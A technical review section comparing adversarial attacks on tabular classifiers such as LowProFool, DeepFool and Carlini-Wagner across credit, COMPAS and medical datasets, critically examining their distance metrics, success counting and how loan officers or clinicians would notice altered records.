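Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four public credit datasets: German Credit, Australian Credit, Default Credit Card and Lending Club. They trained a neural network on each, attacked 250 test records, and compared the results with those of DeepFool and FGSM.

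| Dataset | Success: LowProFool | Success: DeepFool | Plain l2: LowProFool | Plain l2: DeepFool | Weighted norm: LowProFool | Weighted norm: DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.21 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

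On all four datasets, DeepFool's changes have the smaller plain norm and LowProFool's have the smaller weighted norm, so each attack does better on the quantity it was designed to minimise. The weighted results confirm that LowProFool's search works, but they are not evidence that an officer would miss its changes, because that depends on the untested assumption that the weighted norm measures what an officer would notice. A more even comparison would multiply every feature by its weight before running DeepFool, so that it also searched for the smallest weighted change.

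FGSM adds little to the comparison. It fooled the model on 59 per cent of the Default Credit Card records and 19 per cent of the German Credit records, and it failed on every record in the other two datasets. Its average plain norm on German Credit was 19.69, more than fifty times LowProFool's.

The averages cover only the records on which an attack succeeded, which favours LowProFool. Ballet and colleagues explain that LowProFool tends to fail on records that are far from the boundary and whose shortest route to it runs through heavily weighted features. DeepFool usually succeeds on these records, but the large weighted changes it makes raise its average. This can't explain the whole gap on German Credit, where LowProFool failed on 15 of the 250 records. For those 15 records alone to explain the difference between 0.039 and 0.076, DeepFool's weighted norm on them would have had to average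 about 0.66, which is incompatible with the standard deviation of 0.077 that Ballet and colleagues report for DeepFool.

The success rates are the more informative finding. In most cases, LowProFool changed the model's decision while keeping its changes small in the features most correlated with the label. On average, this required changes whose unweighted norm was 1.7 times that of DeepFool's. The models evidently relied on weakly correlated features enough for an attacker to exploit them. A bank can check its own model for this weakness without knowing what its officers notice.

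Ballet and colleagues attribute such attacks to a mismatch between the features that the model relies on and those that the expert considers important. A mismatch helps the attack, but the attack can lower the weighted norm even without one. Suppose the model gives income and months an influence of 3 and 1, exactly matching the expert's weights. For an applicant who is 0.5 below the boundary, the smallest change in plain Euclidean distance that reaches the boundary has a weighted norm of 0.453, while the smallest possible weighted norm is 0.354. This is a reduction of 22 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the earlier example. Correcting the model to agree with the experts would therefore reduce the advantage of a low-profile attack but not remove it.

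LowProFool did less well in later tests. Using several measures of imperceptibility, He and colleagues ranked it last among the three unbounded attacks they compared.

### The distance to the nearest real record

A weighted norm of 0.039 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Ballet and colleagues therefore looked for each original record's nearest neighbour, the real record at the smallest weighted distance from it, and compared the average perturbation with the average distance to this neighbour. A ratio below 100 per cent means that the attack typically moved a record by less than the gap between two similar borrowers. For LowProFool, the averages give these ratios:

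| Dataset | Plain l2 | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 70% | 43% |
| Default Credit Card | 31% | 5.9% |
| Lending Club | 19% | 23% |
| Australian Credit | 190% | 382% |

Ballet and colleagues single out the 5.9 per cent on Default Credit Card. They argue that an altered record is least perceptible when it is closer to its original than to any other record. On Australian Credit, the attack moved records almost four times as far as the distance to their nearest neighbour, measured by the weighted norm. By the same argument, the typical altered record was not imperceptible, although the attack fooled the model 97 per cent of the time.

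These ratios are less certain because the published averages may use the squared weighted norm. Ballet and colleagues square the norm in their formal definition of perceptibility but not in the sum that the attack minimises. If the averages use the squared norm, the 5.9 per cent corresponds to roughly 24 per cent of the distance to the neighbour, and the 382 per cent to about twice that distance. The weighted norm would still favour LowProFool over DeepFool, but by less.

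Averages also hide the records that moved furthest. On Default Credit Card, the plain norm of LowProFool's changes had a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.109, so a minority of records must have moved much further than the mean. This matters because an officer reads one application at a time, and the applicant needs that particular application to pass.

The gap between neighbours also depends on the dataset. It tends to shrink as the dataset gains records, because each borrower is more likely to have a close match, and to grow as researchers add columns, because two borrowers can differ in more ways. The same false income can therefore look small relative to the gap in a sparse dataset and large in a crowded one, even though the loan officer sees an identical form.

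The comparison helps spot very large changes, such as those on Australian Credit, but it is weaker evidence that small changes go unnoticed. Two real neighbours can differ by a year of age and a few thousand in income and both look ordinary, but a smaller change in another direction can make an applicant's entries contradict each other.

### Would a loan officer check these fields?

Most of the datasets in the experiment don't resemble loan applications, which made its test of the premise about income less direct. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists 20 features, and none of them is income. The closest is the instalment rate as a percentage of disposable income. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Australian Credit Approval)*, the donors of Australian Credit replaced all names and values with meaningless symbols to protect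 confidentiality. No expert could say which of its columns deserve a closer look, so a statistical substitute for expert judgment was the only option.

Default Credit Card, the source of the 5.9 per cent, fits the story of a dishonest applicant least well. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) lists its 23 features. Eighteen are the client's repayment status, bills and payments over six months, and another is the amount of credit granted. The bank has these 19 in its own records, so a client can't falsify them on a form. The other four are sex, education, marital status and age.

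Ballet and colleagues also dropped every categorical feature without a natural order and treated whole-number features as continuous. This avoids having to measure the distance between categories, but it leaves out much of what an applicant would state. Thirteen of the 20 features in German Credit are categorical, as are eight of the 14 in Australian Credit. Some of the categorical features in German Credit have an order, such as the amount of savings, but the purpose of the loan and whether the applicant rents or owns a home do not. The published norms therefore do not measure a false answer to either of those two questions.

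Lending Club (now written LendingClub) is the exception, because its applicants state an income. According to the company's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, it has verified the income or its source on 69.6 per cent of the loans issued since 2008, using documents such as payslips and tax forms. This supports the premise that income gets special attention.

A weighted norm reflects the reasons for a check less well. LendingClub looks for conflicting or unusual information, such as an income that is high for the stated job. Raising an income from 60,000 to 80,000 might attract no attention for an engineer but prompt a request for payslips from a cashier. The weighted norm is the same in both cases because income has the same weight for every applicant and unchanged entries, such as the job, add nothing to the norm. LendingClub also selects some applications at random, regardless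 of the size of any false entry.

Some lenders check identity more consistently than income. *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details*, a Bloomberg report in American Banker, says that Prosper verified every borrower's identity but left information such as income and employment unverified on about a quarter of its loans. Its competitor LendingClub verified income on only 35.6 per cent of one of its most popular types of loan in 2016. Prosper's applicants had to give a date of birth, which an identity check would normally cover, so the 40 extra years of age that count as a small change under the correlation weights would be among the first lies caught. Industry executives told Bloomberg that traditional lenders check the income and employment of nearly all new customers, so suitable weights would differ from lender to lender.

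According to the same report, LendingClub tried to verify income or employment in 91.3 per cent of cases for one group of loans, and found that borrowers had materially overstated their income in about 11 per cent of the loans. These borrowers falsified the field that LowProFool is designed to protect. They didn't always lose the loan, because LendingClub might still fund an application if it considered the error immaterial. Tolerating small errors in income is somewhat like applying a threshold to a norm, although the lender's threshold applies to the difference between the income on the form and the income on the payslip.

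Research on loan officers partly supports the premise. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) studied small-business lending, where he could observe all the recorded information available to the officers. They used only a small part of the useful information and concentrated on striking signals, such as large jumps in cash flow, which they treated as a reason to ask further questions. This fits Ballet and colleagues' assumption that officers look at a subset of the information. But officers' attention also depends partly on how unusual a value looks, which a single correlation for the whole column can't capture. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* proposes that officers who are short of time use easily observed signals to decide which applications to read carefully. The attention a false entry receives would then also depend on who submitted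 it.

Researchers may be able to get better weights for income from data that LendingClub has already published. Bank Innovation's *Nearly a third of Lending Club borrowers income is not verified* analysed loans from the first nine months of 2015 and found that the company had classed 28 per cent as "Verified", 43 per cent as "Source Verified" and 29 per cent as "Not Verified". Researchers could use these classes to estimate which combinations of income and other entries lead to a check. The estimate would cover only one field at one lender, and only applications that ended in a loan. To learn how closely officers read the other fields, researchers would still have to ask them or watch them work.

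## Five attacks on five datasets: when the norms disagree

Ballet and colleagues compared attacks by the plain norm and the weighted norm, and the best attack depended on which norm they used. In a broader comparison, He and colleagues tested all five attacks described earlier (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool) on five public datasets and scored the altered records on several measures.

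| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Numerical features | Categorical features | One-hot columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person has a high income | 32,651 | 4 | 8 | 98 |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a good risk | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 58 |
| COMPAS | A defendant's risk of reoffending | 7,214 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Diabetes | Whether a patient has diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
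| Breast Cancer | Whether a tumour is malignant | 569 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

He and colleagues trained three models on each dataset. Logistic regression and the linear support vector classifier (LinearSVC) both add up weighted features, so the boundary between their two answers is straight. The third model, a small neural network, can have a curved boundary. The models' accuracy ranged from 75 to 98 per cent. The researchers left out models built from decision trees, which often do well on tabular data, because these attacks need a gradient and tree models don't provide one. LowProFool handles only numerical features, so they ran it only on Diabetes and Breast Cancer.

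### Seven properties of an unnoticed change

Earlier studies had each looked at one or two aspects of imperceptibility. He and colleagues collected them into a list of seven properties:

- Proximity: the altered record is close to the original, measured by l1, l2 or linf. The experiments report l2 and linf.
- Sparsity: the attack changed few features, measured by l0.
- Deviation: the change is small by the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the features vary together.
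- Sensitivity: the attack left features with a narrow spread of values mostly alone.
- Immutability: features that cannot or should not change, such as race, stay the same.
- Feasibility: every value is possible in practice.
- Feature interdependency: related features still agree with each other.

The first four produce a number for each record. The other three depend on knowing what the columns mean, so He and colleagues assessed them mainly by reading individual records.

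Sensitivity is the only one of the four numbers that the earlier sections have not covered in some form. It divides each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation s and adds up the results:

sensitivity = |δ₁|/s₁ + |δ₂|/s₂ + … + |δₖ|/sₖ

A change of 0.1 counts as 0.5 if the feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, and as 2 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The reasoning is that a shift stands out more in a column where most values are nearly the same. Sensitivity is therefore a weighted l1 norm, like LowProFool's, but the weights come from each column's spread instead of its correlation with the label. The 40 years that the applicant added to their age barely count under the correlation weights, but they would count heavily under sensitivity unless ages in the data varied enormously.

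The published sensitivities appear to be averages per feature, although the printed formula is a sum. A feature scaled to run from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. On Breast Cancer, FGSM moved nearly all 30 features by close to 0.3, so the sum would be at least 15, but the reported figure is 1.99. Rankings within a dataset are the same either way, but applying the printed formula to new data will give much larger values than the published ones.

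Sensitivity covers only numerical features, so a false answer to a categorical question adds nothing to it. It also depends on how far a value moved, not on where it ended up. Raising a patient's body mass index from 30 to 67 scores the same as lowering it from 67 to 30, though only the increase makes the patient highly unusual.

He and colleagues derived the seven properties from earlier papers and from the nature of tabular data, not from watching people read records. Part of the argument for immutability is ethical, because changing an applicant's gender or ethnicity to influence a loan decision would introduce bias. Bias is a reason to object to the attack, but it doesn't make the change easier for a clerk to notice.

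### Ten reversals in thirty-one comparisons

These are the average results for logistic regression. PGD has no separate rows because its results are identical to FGSM's. Logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, so the direction that increases the error is the same everywhere, and PGD's many small steps end at the same point as FGSM's single step.

| Dataset | Attack | l0 | l2 | linf | Sensitivity |
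|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FGSM | 3.68 | 0.564 | 0.300 | 2.49 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 3.71 | 0.522 | 0.408 | 1.58 |
| | DeepFool | 3.95 | 0.636 | 0.419 | 2.39 |
| German Credit | FGSM | 4.31 | 0.584 | 0.300 | 1.12 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 5.01 | 0.623 | 0.415 | 1.07 |
| | DeepFool | 4.65 | 0.644 | 0.336 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS | FGSM | 3.93 | 0.529 | 0.300 | 2.82 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 3.80 | 0.243 | 0.215 | 0.76 |
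| | DeepFool | 3.94 | 0.411 | 0.326 | 1.64 |
| Diabetes | FGSM | 7.44 | 0.784 | 0.300 | 1.69 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 8.00 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.29 |
| | DeepFool | 7.44 | 0.272 | 0.194 | 0.48 |
| | LowProFool | 7.44 | 0.755 | 0.523 | 1.35 |
| Breast Cancer | FGSM | 29.97 | 1.526 | 0.300 | 1.99 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 29.81 | 0.439 | 0.185 | 0.38 |
| | DeepFool | 29.97 | 1.701 | 0.524 | 1.86 |
| | LowProFool | 29.97 | 1.302 | 0.454 | 1.33 |

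On Adult, the Carlini-Wagner attack made smaller changes than FGSM by l2 (0.522 against 0.564) but larger ones by linf (0.408 against 0.3). FGSM shifted nearly all the numbers in a record by 30 per cent of their range. The largest shift the Carlini-Wagner attack made in a record averaged 41 per cent, and its other shifts were smaller. Someone who skims for a single strange value would be more likely to catch the Carlini-Wagner attack, while someone who compares every entry with a document would have about the same number of false entries to find with either attack.

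The norms also disagree on datasets other than Adult. Across all three models, FGSM can be compared 31 times with an unbounded attack that succeeded often enough for He and colleagues to assess it. In ten of these comparisons, the unbounded attack has the smaller l2 and the larger linf. Five of the ten involve LowProFool, which appears in only six of the 31 comparisons.

The experimenters' choice of budget decides many of these comparisons. He and colleagues set FGSM's budget to 0.3, so its linf on Adult is 0.3, and its l2 is 1.88 times that. If that ratio held at other budgets, FGSM's changes would be smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's by both norms at any budget below about 0.28 and larger by both at any budget above 0.41, so the norms would disagree only between those values. A lower budget might fool the model less often, but 0.3 was generous in at least one case. Against LinearSVC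 on Adult, DeepFool succeeded slightly more often than FGSM with an average linf of 0.109. He and colleagues considered testing many budgets on every dataset but judged it impractical.

The l2 and sensitivity rankings differ most on German Credit. FGSM made the smallest changes by l2, followed by Carlini-Wagner and then DeepFool, and sensitivity reverses this order. The disagreement is larger against the neural network, where DeepFool's l2 is almost twice FGSM's (1.127 against 0.593) but its sensitivity is slightly lower (1.09 against 1.14). This is probably because DeepFool sometimes changed a borrower's categorical answers. Each such switch alone has an l2 size of 1.41 and does not affect sensitivity.

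The attacks hardly differ in l0. On Breast Cancer, every attack changed about 30 of the 30 features, and on Diabetes between 7.4 and 8 of the 8. He and colleagues compare this to the way attacks on images alter every pixel. None of the five attacks is designed to keep l0 low, and the researchers recommend that future attacks should be, since a person is less likely to notice a change confined to a few entries.

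An l0 count can also mislead by including changes too small to matter. Against LinearSVC on Breast Cancer, the Carlini-Wagner attack barely worked. It moved the average record by an l2 distance of 0.0018, or about 0.03 per cent of the range per feature. The average l0 was still 29.7 out of 30, the same as for attacks that moved the record hundreds of times further. Rounding the measurements to the precision of the original data would remove most of those changes. A useful count for tables would therefore need a minimum size of change for each column, based on the precision of its recorded values.

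### A budget of 0.3 almost fixes the l2 distance

FGSM's l2 distances carry surprisingly little information about the attack. Suppose a dataset has k numerical features and no feature may move by more than 0.3. The largest possible l2 distance occurs when all of them move by the full amount:

l2 ≤ √(0.3² + 0.3² + … + 0.3²) = 0.3 × √k

This limit assumes that no category changes, which was true of FGSM for the reason explained below. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget unless it reaches the end of its range, so its distances should be just under the limit. They are, on all five datasets:

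| Dataset | Numerical features (k) | Largest possible l2 (0.3 × √k) | FGSM's l2, logistic regression | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 | 0.600 | 0.564 | 94% |
| German Credit | 5 | 0.671 | 0.584 | 87% |
| COMPAS | 4 | 0.600 | 0.529 | 88% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.849 | 0.784 | 92% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.643 | 1.526 | 93% |

One would expect this shortfall from features near the end of their range, because a feature at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 and a feature at 0 cannot fall.

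Measured by l2, FGSM's changes are 2.7 times as large on Breast Cancer as on Adult. The attack moved each number by about the same share of its range in both datasets, but Breast Cancer has 30 columns and Adult has 4. The square root of 30/4 is also 2.7, so the number of columns accounts for the whole difference. The larger l2 distance does not mean that tumour records need larger alterations than income records.

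Dividing l2 by √k removes this effect and gives a typical change per feature, the root mean square, which weights large changes more heavily. It also alters comparisons between datasets for the unbounded attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack had an l2 of 0.439 on Breast Cancer and 0.194 on Diabetes, which suggests that the tumour records needed more than twice the change. Per feature, the figures are much closer, at 0.080 and 0.069. Dividing by √k assumes that a person wouldn't find 30 small errors more noticeable than eight, which may not be true. Reporting l2 and l2/√k along with k would let readers choose between them.

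### Why two attacks never changed a category

FGSM and PGD never altered the categorical features that He and colleagues considered immutable: sex, race and marital status in Adult; sex and race in COMPAS; and two similar columns in German Credit. But when DeepFool attacked the neural network on Adult, it changed race in 648 of 6,513 records, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096.

The budget limits how much FGSM and PGD change the data. As with employment status on the loan form, a budget of 0.3 leaves fractions in the one-hot columns but can't switch the category if the software then picks the column with the largest value. Qolmat, a library for filling in missing data, uses this rule. Choosing the column above 0.5 gives the same result.

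The published distances support this account. FGSM slightly changes every encoded column that the model responds to, and Adult has 98 encoded columns. If the altered records had kept their fractional values, l0 would have been far higher than 3.68. The fractions must therefore have been converted back to whole categories in the records that He and colleagues measured.

They warn that the result doesn't show that FGSM and PGD respect immutable features, since neither attack has any rule about them. A slightly different budget would have shown this. On Adult, a budget of 0.49 limits the l2 distance to 0.98, because only the four numerical features can change. At 0.51, all eight categorical features could change as well, raising the limit to √(4 × 0.51² + 8 × 2), or about 4.1. The two budgets look nearly the same, but the higher one lets an attack change a person's sex, race, occupation and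 marital status in one step.

The same conversion may have weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack keeps l2 low partly by spreading small changes over many columns, and turning fractions back into categories discards its changes to the one-hot columns. On the three datasets with categories, its success rate against logistic regression was about 9 to 13 points lower than DeepFool's. On Diabetes, which has no categories, it was about 3 points lower than DeepFool's and equal to FGSM's. Breast Cancer has no categories either, but the gap with DeepFool there was 8 points, so the conversion can't be the only cause.

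### What counts as a success

He and colleagues conclude that attacks on tabular data face a trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility. Their evidence depends on how they count successes. They count an attack as successful if the model's prediction for the altered record differs from the true label. But the model misclassifies some records before any attack. An attack that leaves such a record unchanged counts as a success, while one that flips the prediction to the correct label counts as a failure.

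An attack that flips every answer therefore has a success rate equal to the model's original accuracy, and an attack that does nothing has a success rate equal to the model's original error rate. The results for LinearSVC match this closely:

| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | DeepFool's success rate | Error rate before the attack | Carlini-Wagner's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.4% | 85.3% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
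| German Credit | 80.5% | 81.3% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| COMPAS | 80.0% | 79.8% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Diabetes | 76.6% | 75.8% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| Breast Cancer | 97.4% | 98.4% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The small mismatches probably arise because the attacks ran on fewer records than the accuracy test. On COMPAS, for example, DeepFool produced 1,408 altered records from a test set of 1,443. The percentages for Breast Cancer are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that only 64 of its 114 test records were attacked, so each record accounts for 1.6 percentage points.

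DeepFool evidently changed nearly every prediction on all five datasets. Its success rate was higher on Breast Cancer than on Diabetes because the model was more accurate, not because it was more vulnerable. The Carlini-Wagner attack almost never succeeded against LinearSVC. He and colleagues suggest that it failed because this model's loss function lacks a smooth gradient. They excluded this combination from their assessment of imperceptibility because its success rate was below 30 per cent.

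To look for the trade-off between success and imperceptibility, they split the altered records into successes and failures and compared their distances from the originals. For the three unbounded attacks, the successes had moved further. But the failures include two groups of records that would have moved little anyway. On some, the attack made no progress. The model had misclassified others from the start, and these tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction. Both groups lower the average distance of the failures, so at least part of the pattern would appear even if no attacker had to give up imperceptibility to succeed.

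Failed attacks also make the average distances harder to interpret, because He and colleagues average over all altered records, whether or not the attack succeeded. On Adult, the Carlini-Wagner attack has by far the lowest l2 distance against the neural network, 0.187 compared with 0.566 for FGSM. But it succeeded on only 45 per cent of records, so many of the records in that average may have barely changed. Its lead on Diabetes is more convincing, because against logistic regression it matched FGSM's 75 per cent success rate with a quarter of the l2 distance.

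A fairer test would start only from records that the model classifies correctly and compare the attacks on the records that every attack causes it to misclassify.

### An 18-year-old in the over-45 group

He and colleagues also print excerpts from a few records before and after an attack, so a reader can see what a distance means on a form. One is case 285 in COMPAS, a man whom logistic regression had placed in the "Medium-Low" risk class. DeepFool moved him to "High". The study shows six of his eleven features:

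| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 18 |
| Prior offences | 0 | 38 |
| Length of stay in jail | 0 | 799 |
| Age group | Greater than 45 | Greater than 45 |
| Sex | Male | Male |
| Race | Caucasian | Native American |

A clerk could reject this record without seeing the original, because an 18-year-old can't be in the over-45 group and few people that young have 38 prior offences.

The scaled distance can be worked out approximately from the records. A second man in the study, case 501, started at age 83 and also ended at age 18 with 38 prior offences and a length of stay of 799. Two people are unlikely to reach the same three values unless these are the limits of the data, where the software stops a feature from moving further. Prior offences and length of stay therefore each moved across their whole range, a scaled change of 1. If the oldest defendant in the data is between 83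 and 100, the first man's scaled change in age is between 0.76 and 0.95. The switch of race adds 2 to the sum of squares. The changes shown give an l2 of about 2.2, more than five times DeepFool's average of 0.411 on the same model.

The average gives no hint of such a record. According to the published counts, DeepFool changed the race of eight defendants when attacking this model. Eight records with an l2 of 2.2 raise an average over 1,408 records by about 0.01. (The counts themselves need some caution, because those for German Credit are identical to those for COMPAS, number for number, and one set may be a copying error.)

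Correcting the contradiction in case 285 by also moving the record to the "Less than 25" group, as the attack did for the man in case 501, would make it more believable but raise l2 from about 2.2 to about 2.6. He et al. think the consistent age group in case 501 was most likely a coincidence, since DeepFool has no mechanism for keeping related features consistent. Minimising l2 discourages such corrections unless they help to fool the model.

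DeepFool is supposed to find the shortest path to the decision boundary, so it is odd that it pushed three features to their limits. On a model with a straight boundary, it should get there in one step and hardly overshoot. A likely explanation is that the attack worked from the model's probability instead of its score. Logistic regression adds up the features into a score, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, along a curve that is steep near 50 per cent and almost flat near the ends. DeepFool extends the local slope in a straight line, so on this curve it overestimates the distance for any record the model is very sure about. At a score of −1, it would take a step of 1.2 when 1 is enough. At −5, where the probability is 0.7 per cent, it would take a step of 74 when 5 is enough.

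The model would confidently place an 80-year-old with no prior offences in the lower class. A step many times too long would push every feature the model uses to the end of its range, as happened to the three numbers in the table.

The averages also fit this explanation. LinearSVC has a straight boundary like logistic regression and almost the same accuracy, but the usual version produces a score rather than a probability. DeepFool's average l2 on Adult was 0.111 against LinearSVC and 0.636 against logistic regression, and on Breast Cancer it was 0.392 and 1.701. Against logistic regression, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower average l2 than DeepFool on all five datasets, which shouldn't happen often if DeepFool finds the shortest route to a straight boundary. DeepFool's poor results on logistic regression may therefore be due more to how the software applied it than to the method itself.

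### A patient who gains 33 kilograms

The Diabetes cases include several attacks on the same patient. Case 19 is a 24-year-old woman whom logistic regression had correctly classified as not having diabetes. The last two columns compare each change with that attack's average on this dataset and model.

| | Glucose | Blood pressure | Skin-fold thickness | Insulin | Body mass index | Age | l2, at least | Average l2 |
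|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 68 | 28 | 71 | 30.2 | 24 | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 135.98 | 63.93 | 29.18 | 69.29 | 43.22 | 24.32 | 0.32 | 0.194 |
| DeepFool | 159.50 | 62.21 | 30.24 | 51.32 | 49.00 | 32.69 | 0.46 | 0.272 |
| LowProFool | 199.00 | 56.17 | 32.57 | 30.80 | 67.10 | 41.74 | 0.79 | 0.755 |

The minimum distances rest on the same kind of inference as in COMPAS. LowProFool changed glucose to exactly 199 and body mass index to 67.10 for both this patient and case 57, so these are almost certainly the largest values in the data. Neither measurement can be negative, so their ranges are at most 199 and 67.1. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the scaled change is then at least 50/199, or 0.25, in glucose and at least 13/67.1, or 0.19, in body mass index, which gives an l2 distance of at least 0.32. The true distance is larger if the smallest values in the data are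 above zero, or once the other features are included.

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both moved Case 19 at least 1.6 times their average distance, so it is a harder record than most for them. It may be close to typical for LowProFool.

LowProFool's result is peculiar because Ballet and colleagues designed the attack to spare the features most closely correlated with the label. Glucose and body mass index have a strong positive influence on this model's diagnosis, yet LowProFool drove both to their maximum. It also changed all six listed features more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did, both here and in case 57. The weighted norm of its change over these six features is therefore larger whatever the weights. At least on the features shown, LowProFool failed to find a smaller weighted change that the Carlini-Wagner attack found.

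LowProFool probably did poorly in this comparison because of its search, not its feature weights. He and colleagues set λ, which controls how heavily the search penalizes perceptible changes, to 0.5 on both datasets, whereas Ballet and colleagues had tuned λ and the step size for each of theirs. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against weighting features by importance.

He and colleagues judged feasibility by comparing the altered values with medical reference ranges. A glucose reading two hours after a test drink is normal below 140 and indicates diabetes at 200 or more, so 136 is normal and 199 is just below the diabetes threshold. In case 57, LowProFool lowered the patient's insulin from 45 to 2.65, well below the reference range of 16 to 166. A body mass index of 40 or more is severe obesity, and He and colleagues call 67.1 unrealistic. A value that high is rare, but if it is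 the maximum in the data, at least one real patient had it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack made the least noticeable changes to the Diabetes records, as measured by l2, linf and sensitivity. In its version of case 19, the only impossible value among the six features shown is the age of 24.32, which rounds back to 24. But a doctor who knows the patient would still be startled by the rise in her body mass index from 30.2 to 43.2. If she is 1.60 metres tall, her weight has gone from 77 to 111 kilograms.

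A doctor who has only the altered row might become suspicious for a different reason. The fold of skin and fat on the back of the patient's upper arm has thickened only from 28 to 29.2 millimetres, which is little for someone 33 kilograms heavier. This small change counts in the attack's favour because it keeps the norm low, but a larger one would have made the record more consistent.

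## A benchmark on eleven datasets, and what its distances can and cannot show

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues repeated their comparison of attacks with eleven datasets instead of five. They kept FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool and replaced LowProFool with BIM. The benchmark appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and as a journal article in November 2025. The journal version changes several formulas and attributes one important result to a different model.

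| Dataset | Field | Records | Numerical features | One-hot columns | Error rate of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Finance | 32,561 | 6 | 99 | 17% |
| Electricity | Energy | 45,312 | 7 | 7 | 34% |
| COMPAS | Justice | 16,644 | 8 | 50 | 33% |
| Higgs | Physics | 1,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 36% |
| house_16H | Finance | 22,784 | 16 | 0 | 30% |
| jm1 | Software | 10,885 | 21 | 0 | 19% |
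| Breast Cancer | Healthcare | 569 | 30 | 0 | 6% |
| White wine | Chemistry | 4,898 | 11 | 0 | 33% |
| Red wine | Chemistry | 1,599 | 11 | 0 | 28% |
| phoneme | Speech | 5,404 | 5 | 0 | 29% |
| MiniBooNE | Physics | 130,064 | 50 | 0 | 23% |

Some datasets have the same names as in the 2024 study, but not always the same records and columns. COMPAS now has 16,644 records and 58 columns, compared with 7,214 and 23 in the earlier version, so the distances in the two studies aren't comparable.

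The four models are logistic regression, a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer, which are larger networks that learn how features relate to each other. As a baseline, He and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the records, without using the model, to measure how often any disturbance produces a wrong answer. In the preprint, the noise's success rate reached 65.9 per cent in at least one setting, so a success rate of 60 per cent is not by itself evidence that an attack works better than random noise.

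On Electricity, every attack fooled three of the four models almost every time. On Adult and COMPAS, FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded more often than the two attacks that minimise l2. Attacks on the transformers needed larger budgets to succeed on these two datasets.

### Choosing a budget from a success curve

He and colleagues ran the bounded attacks at seven budgets from 0.01 to 1. The preprint adds a budget of 0, meaning no attack. A budget of 1 restricts nothing, because a scaled feature can move from one end of its range to the other.

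For each combination of model, dataset and attack, they looked for the budget at which the success rate stopped rising. They then used the most common value for each attack as its standard setting, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. In the preprint's appendix, 0.3 is the chosen value for FGSM in 23 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, for BIM in 22 and for PGD in 18. On Higgs, the listed budget is 0.07 for all four models, less than a quarter of the standard setting. The procedure measures how much change an attack can use, without considering whether a person would notice it.

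The benchmark also sets a standard budget of 1 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, although both attacks are unbounded. Presumably the software discards or shrinks any result whose l2 distance exceeds 1. If so, the cap would rule out every change of category, which has an l2 size of 1.41. The l2 and linf budgets are also hard to compare, because the l2 distance that an linf budget allows grows with the number of columns. An linf budget of 0.3 allows an l2 distance of 0.67 on phoneme (five columns), 0.99 on the wine data (eleven columns), which is nearly the same as the l2 cap, and 2.12 on MiniBooNE (fifty columns).

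The plateau rule fails when an attack never works, because the success curve is flat from the start and the rule selects the smallest budget. This probably explains why the preprint's appendix lists a budget of 0.01 for Carlini-Wagner in five of the 44 combinations, including phoneme and jm1 with logistic regression.

Some success curves fall as the budget grows. When He and colleagues attacked FTTransformer with BIM on MiniBooNE, success dropped from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent at the largest budgets. The drop came from the attack's search rather than the model, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With smaller steps and twice as many of them, success stayed high at every budget.

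### More changed columns than a valid form allows

The benchmark reports l0 as the share of columns changed. On the numerical datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD usually changed 80 to 100 per cent of the columns. DeepFool mostly changed between 17 and 80 per cent, and Carlini-Wagner between 0 and 74 per cent. Because these figures are averages, the lower ones don't establish that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner changed only some of the columns in each record. A rate of 50 per cent could mean that an attack changed half the columns in every record, or that it changed every column in half the records and left the rest unchanged.

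On the three datasets with categorical columns, FGSM and BIM left those columns almost unchanged when they attacked the neural networks. PGD changed about half of them, whatever the model or dataset. He and colleagues suggest that PGD's projection step, which returns the record to the permitted region, helps it move between categories.

The column counts suggest another explanation. Switching a category changes two one-hot columns, and Adult has eight categorical features, so a valid altered record can differ from the original in at most 16 of the 99 columns, or 16 per cent. For COMPAS the maximum is 16 of 50, or 32 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent is therefore possible only if the altered records contain fractions, such as 0.4 in the "married" column and 0.2 in the "widowed" column.

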